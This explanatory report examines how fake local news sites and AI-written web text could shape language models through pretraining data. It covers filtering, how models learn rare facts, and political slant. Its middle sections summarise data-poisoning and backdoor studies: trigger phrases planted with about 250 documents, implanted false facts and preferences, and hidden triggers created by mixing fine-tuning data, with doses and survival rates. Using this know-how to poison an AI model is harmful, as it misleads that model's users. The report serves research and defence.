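Developers changed how they sort and score pages in 2025 and 2026. For *Olmo 3* (2025), a model from the Allen Institute for AI, researchers divided the pages into 24 topics, such as politics or science and technology, then ranked the pages within each topic by quality and split them into 20 tiers. This method ranks the council story against other pages on its topic instead of against science lessons, so more local reporting could survive. Which version of the story ranks higher still depends on the classifier.

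Beam's developers also sort pages by subject before they apply most of the filters, and they look for near-duplicates only within each subject. This would still catch most copies of the crime story if the sorting program put them all under the same subject. JoyAI-LLM Flash's developers adapted Qwen language models as filters because fixed rules missed differences in quality. Larger models can evaluate an article's argument as well as its vocabulary, but the article rarely contains evidence that the newspaper is fake.

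*CORTEX* (2026) comes closest to addressing false content. Its pipeline includes a rating for factual accuracy, which C4 and DCLM lack, according to its comparison table. A rating model may be able to mark down a page that contradicts well-known facts. It would have much more trouble with a made-up price for a drainage contract or an invented scandal about a little-known politician, because its training data probably contained nothing to check either claim against.

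### Whether crawls with more AI text train worse models

Researchers at Hugging Face, who built FineWeb, looked for signs that AI-written text was already harming models. For each of the 96 crawls, they trained two small models with 1.8 billion weights on different random samples of 27 billion tokens each, and compared the scores on standard benchmarks. Some crawls produced much worse models than others, which the researchers could not explain, but the most recent crawls did well.

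Hugging Face's researchers wondered whether AI-written text was part of the reason. They had no reliable way to detect it, so they counted words and phrases that ChatGPT often used, including "delve", "rich tapestry" and "as a large language model". These appeared at a roughly constant rate until the spring of 2023, then rose steeply. Since the later crawls still trained good models, the researchers concluded that the additional AI text did not seem to do drastic harm and might even help. They warned that this might not hold for much larger training runs.

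The comparison cannot isolate the effect of AI text, because crawls differ in many other ways, and it is also out of date. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate that 7% of pages on .com domains had AI-written or AI-edited text in early 2024, around the time of FineWeb's last crawls, and that 29.5% did by August 2026. The share was about 24% across all domains and 32.8% among English-only pages.

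These estimates cover Common Crawl pages with at least 500 characters of text, and the researchers corrected them for the detectors' errors. AI text was most common on the least-linked sites, at 27.5%, compared with 11.6% on the most central ones. The least-linked group includes many small businesses and local organisations, so AI text is most common where a crawler finds information about a town.

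However, AI text is a poor proxy for deceptive text. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 articles from 1,500 American newspapers in the summer of 2025, which found signs of AI use in about 9% of the articles, mostly at small local outlets. A template story from Metric Media, on the other hand, would probably contain none of the phrases that Hugging Face counted.

The benchmarks would have missed most damage to local knowledge anyway. Penedo and colleagues used tests of common sense, school science and general academic knowledge, and limited the long ones to 1,000 questions each. A model could learn the wrong price for a drainage contract, or that a fictional reporter had covered the council for years, without any change in its score.

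The samples were also too small for this purpose. After deduplication, an average crawl held about 200 billion tokens, and each sample contained roughly an eighth of it. If a crawl contained 20 pages about a county board, a model would have trained on two or three. A full-size model could train on all 20, along with copies from other crawls.

Developers use the same benchmarks to choose their filters, so they can remove local reporting without noticing a loss. Training small models on FineWeb-Edu raised their scores from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. *Gaperon* reports that the classifiers that produce the most efficient training data also tend to rank text resembling benchmark questions highly. Part of such a gain may therefore come from choosing pages that look like exams over pages like a county newspaper's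 account of a council meeting.

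## How few pages can change what a model takes to be fact

Fake articles that get past the filters are a tiny part of a training corpus, but they can be a large part of what it contains about one person or town. Suppose a site publishes 16 stories about a congressional candidate, as the Kalamazoo Beacon did, and each story is 600 tokens long. Those 9,600 tokens are about one part in 100 million of a trillion-token corpus. But if the corpus contains only 32 other pages about the candidate's policies, the 16 stories are a third of its pages on that subject.

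A developer who doubles the corpus by adding novels and physics papers halves the first share but leaves the second unchanged. The training formula suggests that the second share matters more. Suppose all 48 pages contain the words "the candidate's plan would cost", followed by a false figure on the 16 fake pages and the true figure on the other 32. If the model gives the false figure a probability of *p* and the true one 1 − *p*, its total error on these words is

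*E* = −16 log *p* − 32 log(1 − *p*)

This is smallest when *p* = 16/48, or one third, however large the corpus is.

Unlike this ideal, real models have a limited number of weights and use the same ones for every subject, so text about other things can overwrite what a model learned from the 48 pages. A model may also learn nothing from so few pages.

### How many pages a model needs to learn a rare fact

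*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) is the classic study of this question. For each of thousands of quiz questions, the researchers counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. People did best on the questions with few such documents, so those questions were not simply harder. But the counts are rough, because only a third of the 300 documents the researchers read contained enough information to answer the question.

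To test whether the documents caused the difference, the researchers trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. The second model did much worse on questions that had many relevant documents in the original training data. It did about as well as the first on questions that had only a few, because the first model had also done badly on those. Some of BLOOM's correct answers about rare subjects may therefore have been good guesses. A model of that period would probably have learned little from 20 pages about a county board, whether the pages were true or false.

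Larger models can learn from less text. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics, from broad ones with millions of published works to narrow ones with fewer than 50. They used an automated system to check how accurate the references were, then fitted a formula to the results of 16 models of known size:

quality = σ(α log₁₀ *P* + β log₁₀ *S* + γ)

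Here *P* is the number of weights and *S* is the number of published works on the topic. The function σ keeps the result between 0 and 1, and the Greek letters in the brackets are constants. The formula explains 60% of the variation across the 16 models. Near the middle of the curve, ten times as many works on a topic raised the score by about 0.08. Within the Llama family, ten times as many weights raised it by about 0.22.

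Smith and colleagues suggest that a model has to store more facts than it can keep apart, so the facts interfere with one another. The model still learns a fact if the training text repeats it often enough or if the model is large enough to reduce the interference. If this is right, a larger model is better at learning from a handful of pages, whether they contain a newspaper's report on a drainage contract or a false one.

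How well a model learns rare facts depends on more than its size. *From Data to Knowledge* (Christoph, Ploner and colleagues, 2025) compared models of different designs and sizes trained on the same data. Most did about equally well on frequent facts but differed noticeably on rare ones. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked what a model learned and forgot during pretraining. The model learned about 8% of the facts that appeared ten times or fewer, and forgot about 5% of those that appeared at least a thousand times. A test of one model's local knowledge is therefore a poor guide to another's.

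The newest models store far more rare facts than BLOOM seemed to, but they often fail to recall them. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They checked whether each model could supply a fact when given the text leading up to it, then asked ordinary questions about the same facts. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could supply 95% to 98% of the facts in the original context, but without reasoning first, they could not reliably answer questions about 25% to 33% of them. These models had stored rare facts almost as often as popular ones, but their recall of rare facts was often more than 25 percentage points lower. When allowed to reason before answering, models recalled 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly.

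Wikipedia is an easy case, because developers favour it and many other sites copy it. Few facts about a county board come from sources that are so favoured or so widely copied. But a model might still store a fake site's claim, not repeat it in answer to a plain question, and yet produce it when a user pastes in a paragraph that resembles the original article. A test for contamination that used only plain questions would miss such a claim.

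A rare fact is not necessarily fragile once a model has learned it. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026), researchers changed individual facts in four models and looked for damage to related ones. Popular facts turned from correct to incorrect more often than rare ones did. The updates were deliberate, so the result may not apply to pretraining, but it is evidence against assuming that models always lose local knowledge first.

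### When pages disagree

The error formula treats every page the same, but a page's style also seems to matter. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and gave each two conflicting sets of facts, with different birth dates, birthplaces, universities, degree subjects and employers. For each person, five short biographies in one style gave the first set, and five in another style gave the second. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights on all the biographies, then checked which set the model assigned the higher probability.

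| Styles compared | How often the model preferred the first |
|---|---|
| Newspaper and novel | 63.9% |
| Newspaper and social media | 60.7% |
| Newspaper and scientific report | 50.3% |
| Correct spelling and poor spelling | 59.5% |

In another family of models, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size, reaching 77.3% in a model with 6.9 billion parameters.

Li and colleagues think models learn which kinds of text usually agree with the rest of the corpus and give those more weight. To test this, they attributed statements to two groups of made-up newspapers and added other texts, most of which supported the first group. The model then favoured the first group on new facts where no other text supported either side. The researchers could also remove or reverse the preference for newspaper style over novels by the same method.

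Fake local news sites use the style that won these comparisons. If the only other account of a council meeting is a resident's misspelt Facebook post, a model may lean towards the fake site's version even when there is only one page of each. Style gives the fake site no advantage over a real newspaper, so the outcome is more likely to depend on how many pages support each version. Five AI rewrites of one mistaken report would then count as five texts that agree.

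A network that mostly publishes correct petrol prices might even make a model more likely to learn its occasional false stories as fact, if the text names the site or has some other recognisable feature. That goes beyond what Li and colleagues tested. They fine-tuned on invented biographies instead of pretraining on real web pages, and most of the preferences they found in Llama 2 were modest.

### What the poisoning experiments planted

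The number people quote most often in this debate, 250 documents, comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens.

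In a second experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. Again, the number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their share of the data.

This study is the source of the DFRLab's premise that a few hundred planted documents can compromise a large model. It does not support the DFRLab's conclusion about propaganda, because none of the models learned a false claim and they wrote normally unless the trigger appeared.

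Ordinary pages also have little reason to contain the trigger phrase, so the poisoned documents, though a minute share of the corpus, were practically the only ones that could teach the model what follows it. Propaganda about the war in Ukraine, by contrast, competes with a vast amount of other reporting. An invented scandal about a county clerk would have less competition and so comes closer to the experiment, but a model would still have to learn who did what, which is more complicated than switching to random text. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more documents, and they did not test whether the effect survives realistic fine-tuning.

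In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) had already tested false claims without a trigger. They trained models with up to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens and poisoned 0.1% of the data. Some of the planted text favoured one product over another or made a false factual comparison, such as that California is larger than Texas. After fine-tuning, the models still leaned towards the planted answers, including on questions worded differently from those in the training data.

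However, 0.1% is a large share. In a trillion-token corpus, it would be a billion tokens, nearly as many as in the whole NELA-PS collection of pink slime articles, which covers thousands of subjects. Zhang and colleagues tested lower rates only for an attack that makes the model produce gibberish when it sees a trigger, and that attack still worked at 0.001%.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tested lower rates for opinions. They planted short passages that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, then measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the planted company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. These are the results for their largest model, which has 1.3 billion weights:

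| Planted share of tokens | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

Even the lowest rate had a clear effect on the pretrained model, but fine-tuning removed most of it. The smallest model, with 65 million weights, kept about 40% of the effect at the highest rate. The passages in these tests imitated a conversation between a user and an assistant. When Graf and colleagues removed the speaker labels, which made the passages look more like ordinary prose, fine-tuning eliminated the effect in the largest model.

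This result is the most reassuring for anyone worried about fake local news, but it conflicts with Zhang and colleagues' finding that planted beliefs last. The two teams used different fine-tuning data and methods, and neither study explains why the results differ. Preferences may also be easier to remove than local facts, because fine-tuning can teach a model to compare companies even-handedly but rarely covers county affairs.

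Graf and colleagues also followed planted comments through the filters for Dolma 3, the corpus behind the Olmo 3 models. Of the pages whose comments made it into the extracted text, 5.5% passed. If fake local articles passed at that rate, about 4,500 would have to be crawled for 250 to reach the corpus, though clean news prose probably does better than a page with comments. Having a model rewrite the text, as Nemotron-CC's developers do, removed the kind of planted text that teaches a model to produce gibberish, but about two thirds of the planted opinions survived. A defence that works against Souly and colleagues' attack can therefore fail against an ordinary false claim.

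Alber and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2025 that medical language models are vulnerable to poisoned data, even though medicine is better covered than local politics and might seem harder to poison. According to Tian and Rizoiu's *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026), Alber's team had clinicians do a blind review of the models' text for harm. Reading the text is closer to what a user would experience than comparing probabilities.

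Adding clean data does not always weaken poisoned data either. Clarke and colleagues found in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) that poisoned fine-tuning examples with little or no effect on their own can create a hidden trigger when mixed with clean examples of the same kind.

### False facts that hold up under questioning

A model that repeats a false claim once may retract it as soon as a user objects. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how firmly training can fix such claims in a model. For each of 24 false facts of varying plausibility, they fine-tuned Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights, on 40,000 AI-written documents that treated the false fact as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

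| Kind of false fact | Example | Under questioning |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Held |
| Earlier event that could have happened | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Held |
| Technical claim that sounds plausible | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly held |
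| Claim that contradicts basic knowledge | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Often failed |

To challenge the false facts, the researchers told the models that their training had included something false and that they should rely on common sense. They also asked the models to find the mistake in a text that contained the false fact, and had another AI model argue against them for four turns. The model taught a wrong law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text. In a separate test, giving a reasoning model more time to think made almost no difference.

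False local news would usually be plausible to a model, because no general knowledge rules out a wrong contract price or a council vote that never took place. Slocum and colleagues found that the probability a model gave to a false fact before training on it was a good predictor of how well the fact held afterward.

Models that had only read a false fact in their instructions gave it up much more easily than models trained on it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports a similar weakness, even in models specially trained to accept facts from the prompt. So a user can probably talk a chatbot out of a claim it just found by live search more easily than out of one it learned in training.

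Teaching a model a false fact usually took between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. For plausible false facts, a smaller set worked if the model trained on it repeatedly. Using many different kinds of document had little effect on answers to direct questions but made models more likely to apply the false fact in other tasks. It hardly mattered whether the documents cited famous institutions, fictional ones or none. This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' results on style, but the biographies in that study contradicted one another, while Slocum and colleagues' documents all agreed. Signs of reliability may matter mainly when the training documents disagree.

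Tian and Rizoiu used real misinformation from the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, when Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had actually taken some kind of legal action against 183 people and charged 24 over fires they had allegedly lit on purpose. The researchers trained a model on 100 passages from the misleading posts, and others on corrected versions or neutral text, then asked for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires. After training on the misleading posts, 15 of 36 answers mentioned arson arrests, compared with three after training on the corrected versions and one after training on the neutral text.

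Only seven of those 15 answers gave the number 183. Others said police had arrested 13, 18 or 133 people. The wording affected the answers more than the number did. When the researchers wrote new passages that combined the correct figure of 24 with the phrase "arrests for arson", 58% of answers still claimed arrests. Similarly, someone checking whether a model repeats a fake site's exact contract price could find nothing, even though the model still describes the contract as corrupt.

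These experiments also bear on the DFRLab's claim that only a complete retraining can remove harmful content. Tian and Rizoiu taught models false capital cities, then continued training in two ways. Text that did not mention the countries left the false answers in place, but statements of the true capitals corrected almost all the direct answers without a complete retraining.

The correction had limits, however. The researchers tested the corrected models with a game that required them to use the capitals indirectly. Models trained on the false statements in place of the true ones did no better than chance, while models never trained on the false statements got 88% right after the same correction. When the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones, as they usually would on the web, the corrected models got 83% right.

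### What this means for a single site

The experiments are easier to compare if one converts the planted text into stories of 600 tokens.

| Experiment | Planted text per claim or behaviour | Equivalent in stories | Share of training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, gibberish in the largest models | 420,000 tokens | 700 | 0.00016% |
| Graf and colleagues, lowest rate in the largest model | About 520,000 tokens | 870 | 0.001% |
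| Zhang and colleagues, one comparison | About 1 million tokens | 1,700 | 0.001% |
| Slocum and colleagues, one false fact | 1 to 5 million tokens | 1,700 to 8,300 | About half the documents |
| Tian and Rizoiu, bushfire arrests | About 4,500 tokens | 7 or 8 | 1.76% |

The figure for Zhang and colleagues is calculated as if the planted text were divided equally among their 100 comparisons. The range for Slocum and colleagues is the amount at which models usually began treating false facts as true.

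No single threshold fits these results. Tian and Rizoiu needed very little text because they trained an existing model briefly, and the false posts made up a sizeable part of that training data. A web page never makes up so large a share of a pretraining corpus. Souly and colleagues needed only a tiny share of the data because no other text competed with theirs.

The 16 stories on a site like the Beacon are less than a fortieth of the smallest amount used in the pretraining experiments, so one small site is unlikely to overturn something a model has learned from many other pages. An automated story published on 850 domains comes closer to the amount in the experiments, until deduplication removes most of the copies.

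If a site invents a scandal about an official whom no one else writes about, the model has no competing account to overturn, so the studies of rare facts are a better guide than the poisoning experiments. Those studies suggest that large models can store facts from a few pages but often fail to recall them. No study covered here planted a few articles resembling local news about an otherwise unknown person in a large pretraining corpus and then tested the finished assistant, so the minimum number of pages is unknown.

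### Whether rare facts disappear as models learn from models

Machine-written articles could also harm local knowledge even if they contain nothing false. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a review of research on rare knowledge, cites work by Shumailov and colleagues that describes model collapse as a loss of rare information. According to the review, models still fail on rare and specialised subjects even though their average performance has improved.

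The mechanism resembles what happens when a small sample misses a rare species. Suppose a fact appears in a share *q* of the documents that a model writes, and the next model trains only on *n* of those documents. The chance that none of them contains the fact is

(1 − *q*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*nq*)

where *nq* is the number of documents one would expect to contain it. If that number is 100, the fact is practically certain to survive. At three, the chance of losing it is about 5%, and at one it is about 37%. The next generation brings the same risk again. Once the fact has gone, later models cannot recover it from the output of earlier ones. News about a president is safe under these conditions, but a county's drainage contract is not.

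Critics reply that developers keep human writing and add machine-written text alongside it. If so, the original article remains available to every later model, although its share of the corpus shrinks.

Old crawls still hold many articles from local newspapers that have since closed. The danger is that these articles will become a smaller share of the text about their subject. If a corpus has 200 real articles about a county and AI sites add 50 of their own each year, the real ones make up only half of the total after four years, even though none have been lost.

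When a county has lost its last local news source, no local newsroom reports on new events there. The council may still publish minutes and press releases, and regional papers may occasionally cover the county, but a site that rewrites other people's reporting soon runs out of material. It can then recycle official statements, drop the county or make things up. Later models would have little information about these events because nobody had reported on them, and keeping the old data would not help.

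Some towns fall between these cases because their newspaper still publishes but blocks Common Crawl's crawler. The corpus may then receive only AI rewrites of the newspaper's stories, and details can disappear or change with each rewrite. If a detail has a 95% chance of surviving one rewrite, it has a 77% chance of surviving five in a row. The critics' condition holds for the newspaper's readers, but not for a model trained on the crawl.

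## Whether slanted news shifts a model's politics

A partisan site can influence a model without publishing anything false. Suppose a fake local news site covers a county race in which one candidate wants to raise the sales tax. Its articles call the plan a "tax grab", quote her opponent at length and never mention that the opponent's firm has a contract with the county. These articles could affect a model trained on them in three ways. The model's general leaning could shift, slightly changing its answers to questions about taxes anywhere. Its account of this candidate could turn hostile while its other answers stay the same. It could also lack any information about the contract, because no page in its training data mentions it.

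Most researchers have measured models' general political leaning, usually with questionnaires. The best evidence about slant toward particular leaders and institutions comes from China, and it concerns a national government rather than local news sites.

### Chinese state media in training data

In their *Nature* paper *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied two collections of what they call state-coordinated media. The first has 530,694 newspaper articles that follow scripts written by the Chinese government, and the second has 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. Running some of the scripted articles in commercial newspapers hid the government's role from readers.

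The researchers looked for this text in the Chinese portion of CulturaX, an open corpus derived from Common Crawl. They split its 189 million documents into five-word sequences and compared them with the state articles. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, shared enough wording to count as matches. That is 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the name. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news domains, so a developer who blocked those domains would still have kept most of the matches.

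Commercial models have probably trained on state media too. When the researchers gave several of them the first half of 20-word phrases typical of state media, the models completed between 3% and almost 10% correctly. Messing, a co-author of the paper, reports that newer models complete substantially more of them.

Waight and colleagues tested how such text affects a model's answers by continuing the pretraining of the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2, which had seen relatively little Chinese. They trained one copy on scripted news, another on unscripted news from state-controlled media about similar topics and dates, and a third on random CulturaX pages that matched neither. They then gave each copy standard fine-tuning in English, asked it 144 questions about China in Chinese, and compared its answers with those of a model without the extra pretraining.

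A model retrained on only 6,400 scripted articles gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while a copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country. Unscripted news had a weaker effect, which suggests that the government's wording matters as well as the choice of events. But training on the random pages also made answers more favourable, so the scripts do not explain the whole change.

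The effect was strongest in Chinese, weaker in Japanese, and weaker still in Korean, which shares fewer tokens with Chinese than Japanese does. Commercial models show a similar pattern. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which, and judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government in 75.3% of cases. For questions that were not about China, the figure was about 50%. Larger models did no better. When a language model did the judging, it rated the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government in 68.8% of cases for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus.

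Waight and colleagues also tested models on 37 countries whose main language has few speakers elsewhere. Where the press was less free, the models' answers tended to favour the government more in the local language than in English. These comparisons cannot show how commercial models would have answered without state media in their training data, because people who write in a country's language may view its government more favourably for other reasons. Only the Llama experiment changed the training data and measured the result.

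### What carries over to small American and British sites

Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence if it publishes a lot of text, phrases its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is scarce in training data and used mostly in one country.

Metric Media's template stories are consistent, but most of them concern subjects like petrol prices. The volume is also much smaller, since NELA-PS would make up at most about 0.014% of a ten-trillion-token corpus. That is less than a hundredth of the Chinese match rate, although that rate counts documents rather than tokens. English text is also plentiful and comes from many countries, so an American or British network would only add to an enormous amount of other text about national politics. A fake newspaper in Welsh would be closer to the Chinese case, because Welsh text is scarce and comes mostly from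 one country.

A county resembles a small language in that few other pages mention it. In the Chinese data, 1.64% of all documents matched, but up to 24% of those about a given leader or institution did. A few articles could likewise make up most of what a corpus contains about a county official. However, an official's name has only two or three tokens for the model to associate with a set of articles, compared with thousands of distinctive tokens in a language. The smallest dose that Waight and colleagues report was also 400 times the Kalamazoo Beacon's 16 stories. Their experiment makes it plausible that slanted text can change how a model describes a politician, but it does not show that one small site could do it.

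The way state text spread to other websites applies more directly to fake local news. Princeton SPIA (2026) describes the same phrasing moving through newspapers, apps and reposts until it looks like part of the wider information environment. Pink slime outlets also copy one another, and outside sites sometimes pick up a content farm's invented stories, so a list of fake local news sites would miss the copies on those outside sites.

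### Partisan news and a model's general leaning

An early experiment suggests that ordinary partisan news changes a model's general leaning only slightly. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued the pretraining of two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on separate left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning collections of text from established news outlets or Reddit. They scored the models' responses to the 62 statements of the political compass test before and after this training. The test places people on social and economic scales from −10 to 10.

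Left-leaning text generally moved the models left and right-leaning text moved them right. But news changed RoBERTa's social score by an average of only 0.64 points and its economic score by 0.90. Reddit text changed the social score by 1.60 and the economic score by 0.61. Training on more text, or on the same text more times, did not push the model to the extremes.

Some models were trained only on partisan news in this extra stage. If that shifts a score by less than 5% of the scale on average, a small share of partisan articles in a huge corpus should shift it much less. But these models are now very old, and larger ones may respond differently.

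Feng and colleagues also built misinformation detectors from the altered versions of RoBERTa. Detectors trained on left-leaning text were stricter with right-leaning media and more lenient with left-leaning media, and the reverse was true of those trained on right-leaning text. A filter built on a slanted model could therefore remove one party's fake newspapers and keep the other's.

The corpora are not politically balanced. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled open training data, excluding code and mathematics, and used two language models to classify the documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

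| Data | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining of Olmo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining of Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining of Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example dialogues | Fine-tuning of Olmo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Ranked answers | Fine-tuning of Olmo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

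In tests, the sorting missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, so the real imbalance may be larger. The researchers then compared the documents' stances on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, with the models' answers to statements from European voting guides. The average correlation was 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match.

Ceron and colleagues caution that this does not prove the data caused the answers. Another reason for doubt is that the pretraining corpora matched one another even more closely, at 0.96 on average, so a model would probably match a corpus it wasn't trained on almost as well as its own.

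Their percentages still allow a rough estimate of the effect fake local news could have. Suppose every article in NELA-PS were right-leaning political writing and the whole collection entered a ten-trillion-token corpus with Dolma 3's proportions. If shares of documents are treated as shares of text, the right-leaning part would grow from 2.17% to about 2.18%. The real effect would be smaller, because most of these articles are not political. The 51 Democratic-aligned sites that Axios found in 2022 would each have to publish about 20 times as much as a NELA-PS site to have an equally small effect in the other direction. Neither party's networks produce enough text to shift a model's general leaning through volume alone.

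### When models learn from their own news articles

A small slant might still grow if models learn from news that earlier models wrote. Wang, Wu and colleagues tested this in *Bias Amplification* (2024) with the small version of GPT-2, which has about 124 million weights. They fine-tuned it on 1,518 real articles about American politics, split equally among outlets that the ratings company AllSides classes as left, centre and right. The model then wrote its own version of each article, and the next generation trained on those versions. They repeated this for ten rounds.

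A classifier labeled 46.8% of GPT-2's articles right-leaning before this training. The share rose to 53.7% after training on the balanced set of real articles, and peaked at 67.6% in the sixth generation trained on machine-written articles. When the researchers added a random 10% of the real articles to each generation's training data, the final share was 41.9%. Keeping all earlier training data limited the share about as well.

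In a second experiment, which began with only centrist articles, the share of centrist output rose from 72.9% to 88.2% even though the researchers kept mixing real articles back in. Those articles were centrist too, so they reinforced the already dominant pattern. A developer who preserves old articles about a county also preserves their slant.

Besides the size of the model, these results are limited by the quality of the text. Without real articles, the text became repetitive, and a classifier trained on proper news may not classify such text reliably. Wang and colleagues follow one article about Donald Trump's difficulty in softening his immigration policy, and interpret the loss of its critical passages as part of a shift to the right. But the first machine-written version mostly repeats a few sentences, and their own classifier rated it centrist with 99.6% probability. A model that keeps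 repeating itself leaves out most of an article whichever side it favours, so the loss of the critical passages need not indicate a shift to the right.

Newer and larger models seem less prone to this. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models with 1 to 32 billion weights a trait, such as pessimism about Nvidia's shares, then trained each generation on documents written by the previous one. The trait grew in only 12 of 270 runs, and usually stayed the same or faded. In two cases the researchers highlight, it grew with 30 documents per round but not with 50.

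None of these traits was a party preference. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) found that one kind of social bias does grow. It measured how evenly a model recognised the occupations of men and women from their biographies. The gap between men and women generally widened over rounds of training on machine-written text, but stayed fairly steady with human-written text. Nobody seems to have repeated Wang and colleagues' political experiment on a current large model, so it is unclear which of these results better predicts how partisan news would affect one.

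Roe and colleagues reliably made traits grow by repeatedly training the same model to prefer its own recent answers. This method resembles some developers' fine-tuning more than pretraining on web pages. If a political slant grows from one model to the next, fake local news sites may therefore contribute little to it.

### Whether fine-tuning removes the slant

Developers can fine-tune a model to treat political questions even-handedly. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) examined what this does inside the version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. Before fine-tuning, the model completed "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", and described abortion access as "a right, not a privilege". After fine-tuning, it described the health plan neutrally and offered arguments on both sides about abortion.

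Tam used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a pattern in the model's internal activity that separates Republican from Democratic text. Across 84 prompts, scores on this pattern spanned a range of 1.75 before fine-tuning and 0.40 afterwards. When Tam strengthened individual features linked to partisan rhetoric, the original model began to write partisan text, but the fine-tuned one stayed balanced. In earlier work, however, strengthening the whole pattern had made the fine-tuned model reverse its stance on some questions. Tam concludes that fine-tuning keeps partisan knowledge from affecting the output but doesn't erase it, so something else, such as a user's evident party loyalty, might bring it back.

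The study covers one model. Tam derived the pattern from the fine-tuned version, so the scores may not measure partisanship as well in the original. But the change is plain in the text itself, and it fits Graf and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning removed most of a planted preference between companies.

Waight and colleagues, by contrast, found that the pro-government slant in Llama 2 survived standard fine-tuning. Language may explain the difference, since they fine-tuned in English but asked their questions in Chinese, while Tam's prompts were in English. American and British fake newspapers are also in English, so fine-tuning should work better against their slant than it did against the Chinese government's.

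Fine-tuning can introduce its own slant. The two fine-tuning sets that Ceron and colleagues examined were more lopsided than any of the pretraining corpora. In *Quantifying Generative Media Bias*, Trhlik and Stenetorp (2024) had nine models write 56,700 news articles and found a consistent political bias in the fine-tuned models but not in the others. *Fair or Framed?*, a later study of seven models by Yoo and Shin, found that the models' news articles leaned left and were rarely neutral, even when the researchers supplied balanced opinions.

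Tam argues that questionnaires exaggerate this leaning because they force a model to agree or disagree, but this cannot explain the results for whole articles. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) finds that larger fine-tuned models tend towards the libertarian left, but it also warns against assuming that every model has a stable ideological preference. A developer's choice of fine-tuning data probably affects a model's general leaning far more than any fake local news site does.

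A model that is even-handed on national issues may still be unfair to a local politician. Anthropic's "Paired Prompts" test compares a model's responses to political requests from opposing perspectives. To train a model for this test, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) generated 3,240 new pairs of prompts in the test's 60 broad categories. A model could do well on such pairs and still describe a county commissioner as corrupt because a fake newspaper printed the claim a dozen times. Fine-tuning might make the model present the accusation more cautiously, but it cannot supply the information that the accusation is false.

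### Whether opposing networks cancel out

Supporters of both American parties have set up networks of local-looking sites, and their effects on a model's general leaning may partly cancel. Suppose a Republican-aligned network publishes 20 articles attacking a Democratic official in Ohio, and a Democratic-aligned one publishes 20 attacking a Republican in Michigan. The average slant is zero, but the training data now contains a one-sided account of each official. Coverage of an official can balance out only if both networks write about that person, and even then a model may just learn two sets of accusations.

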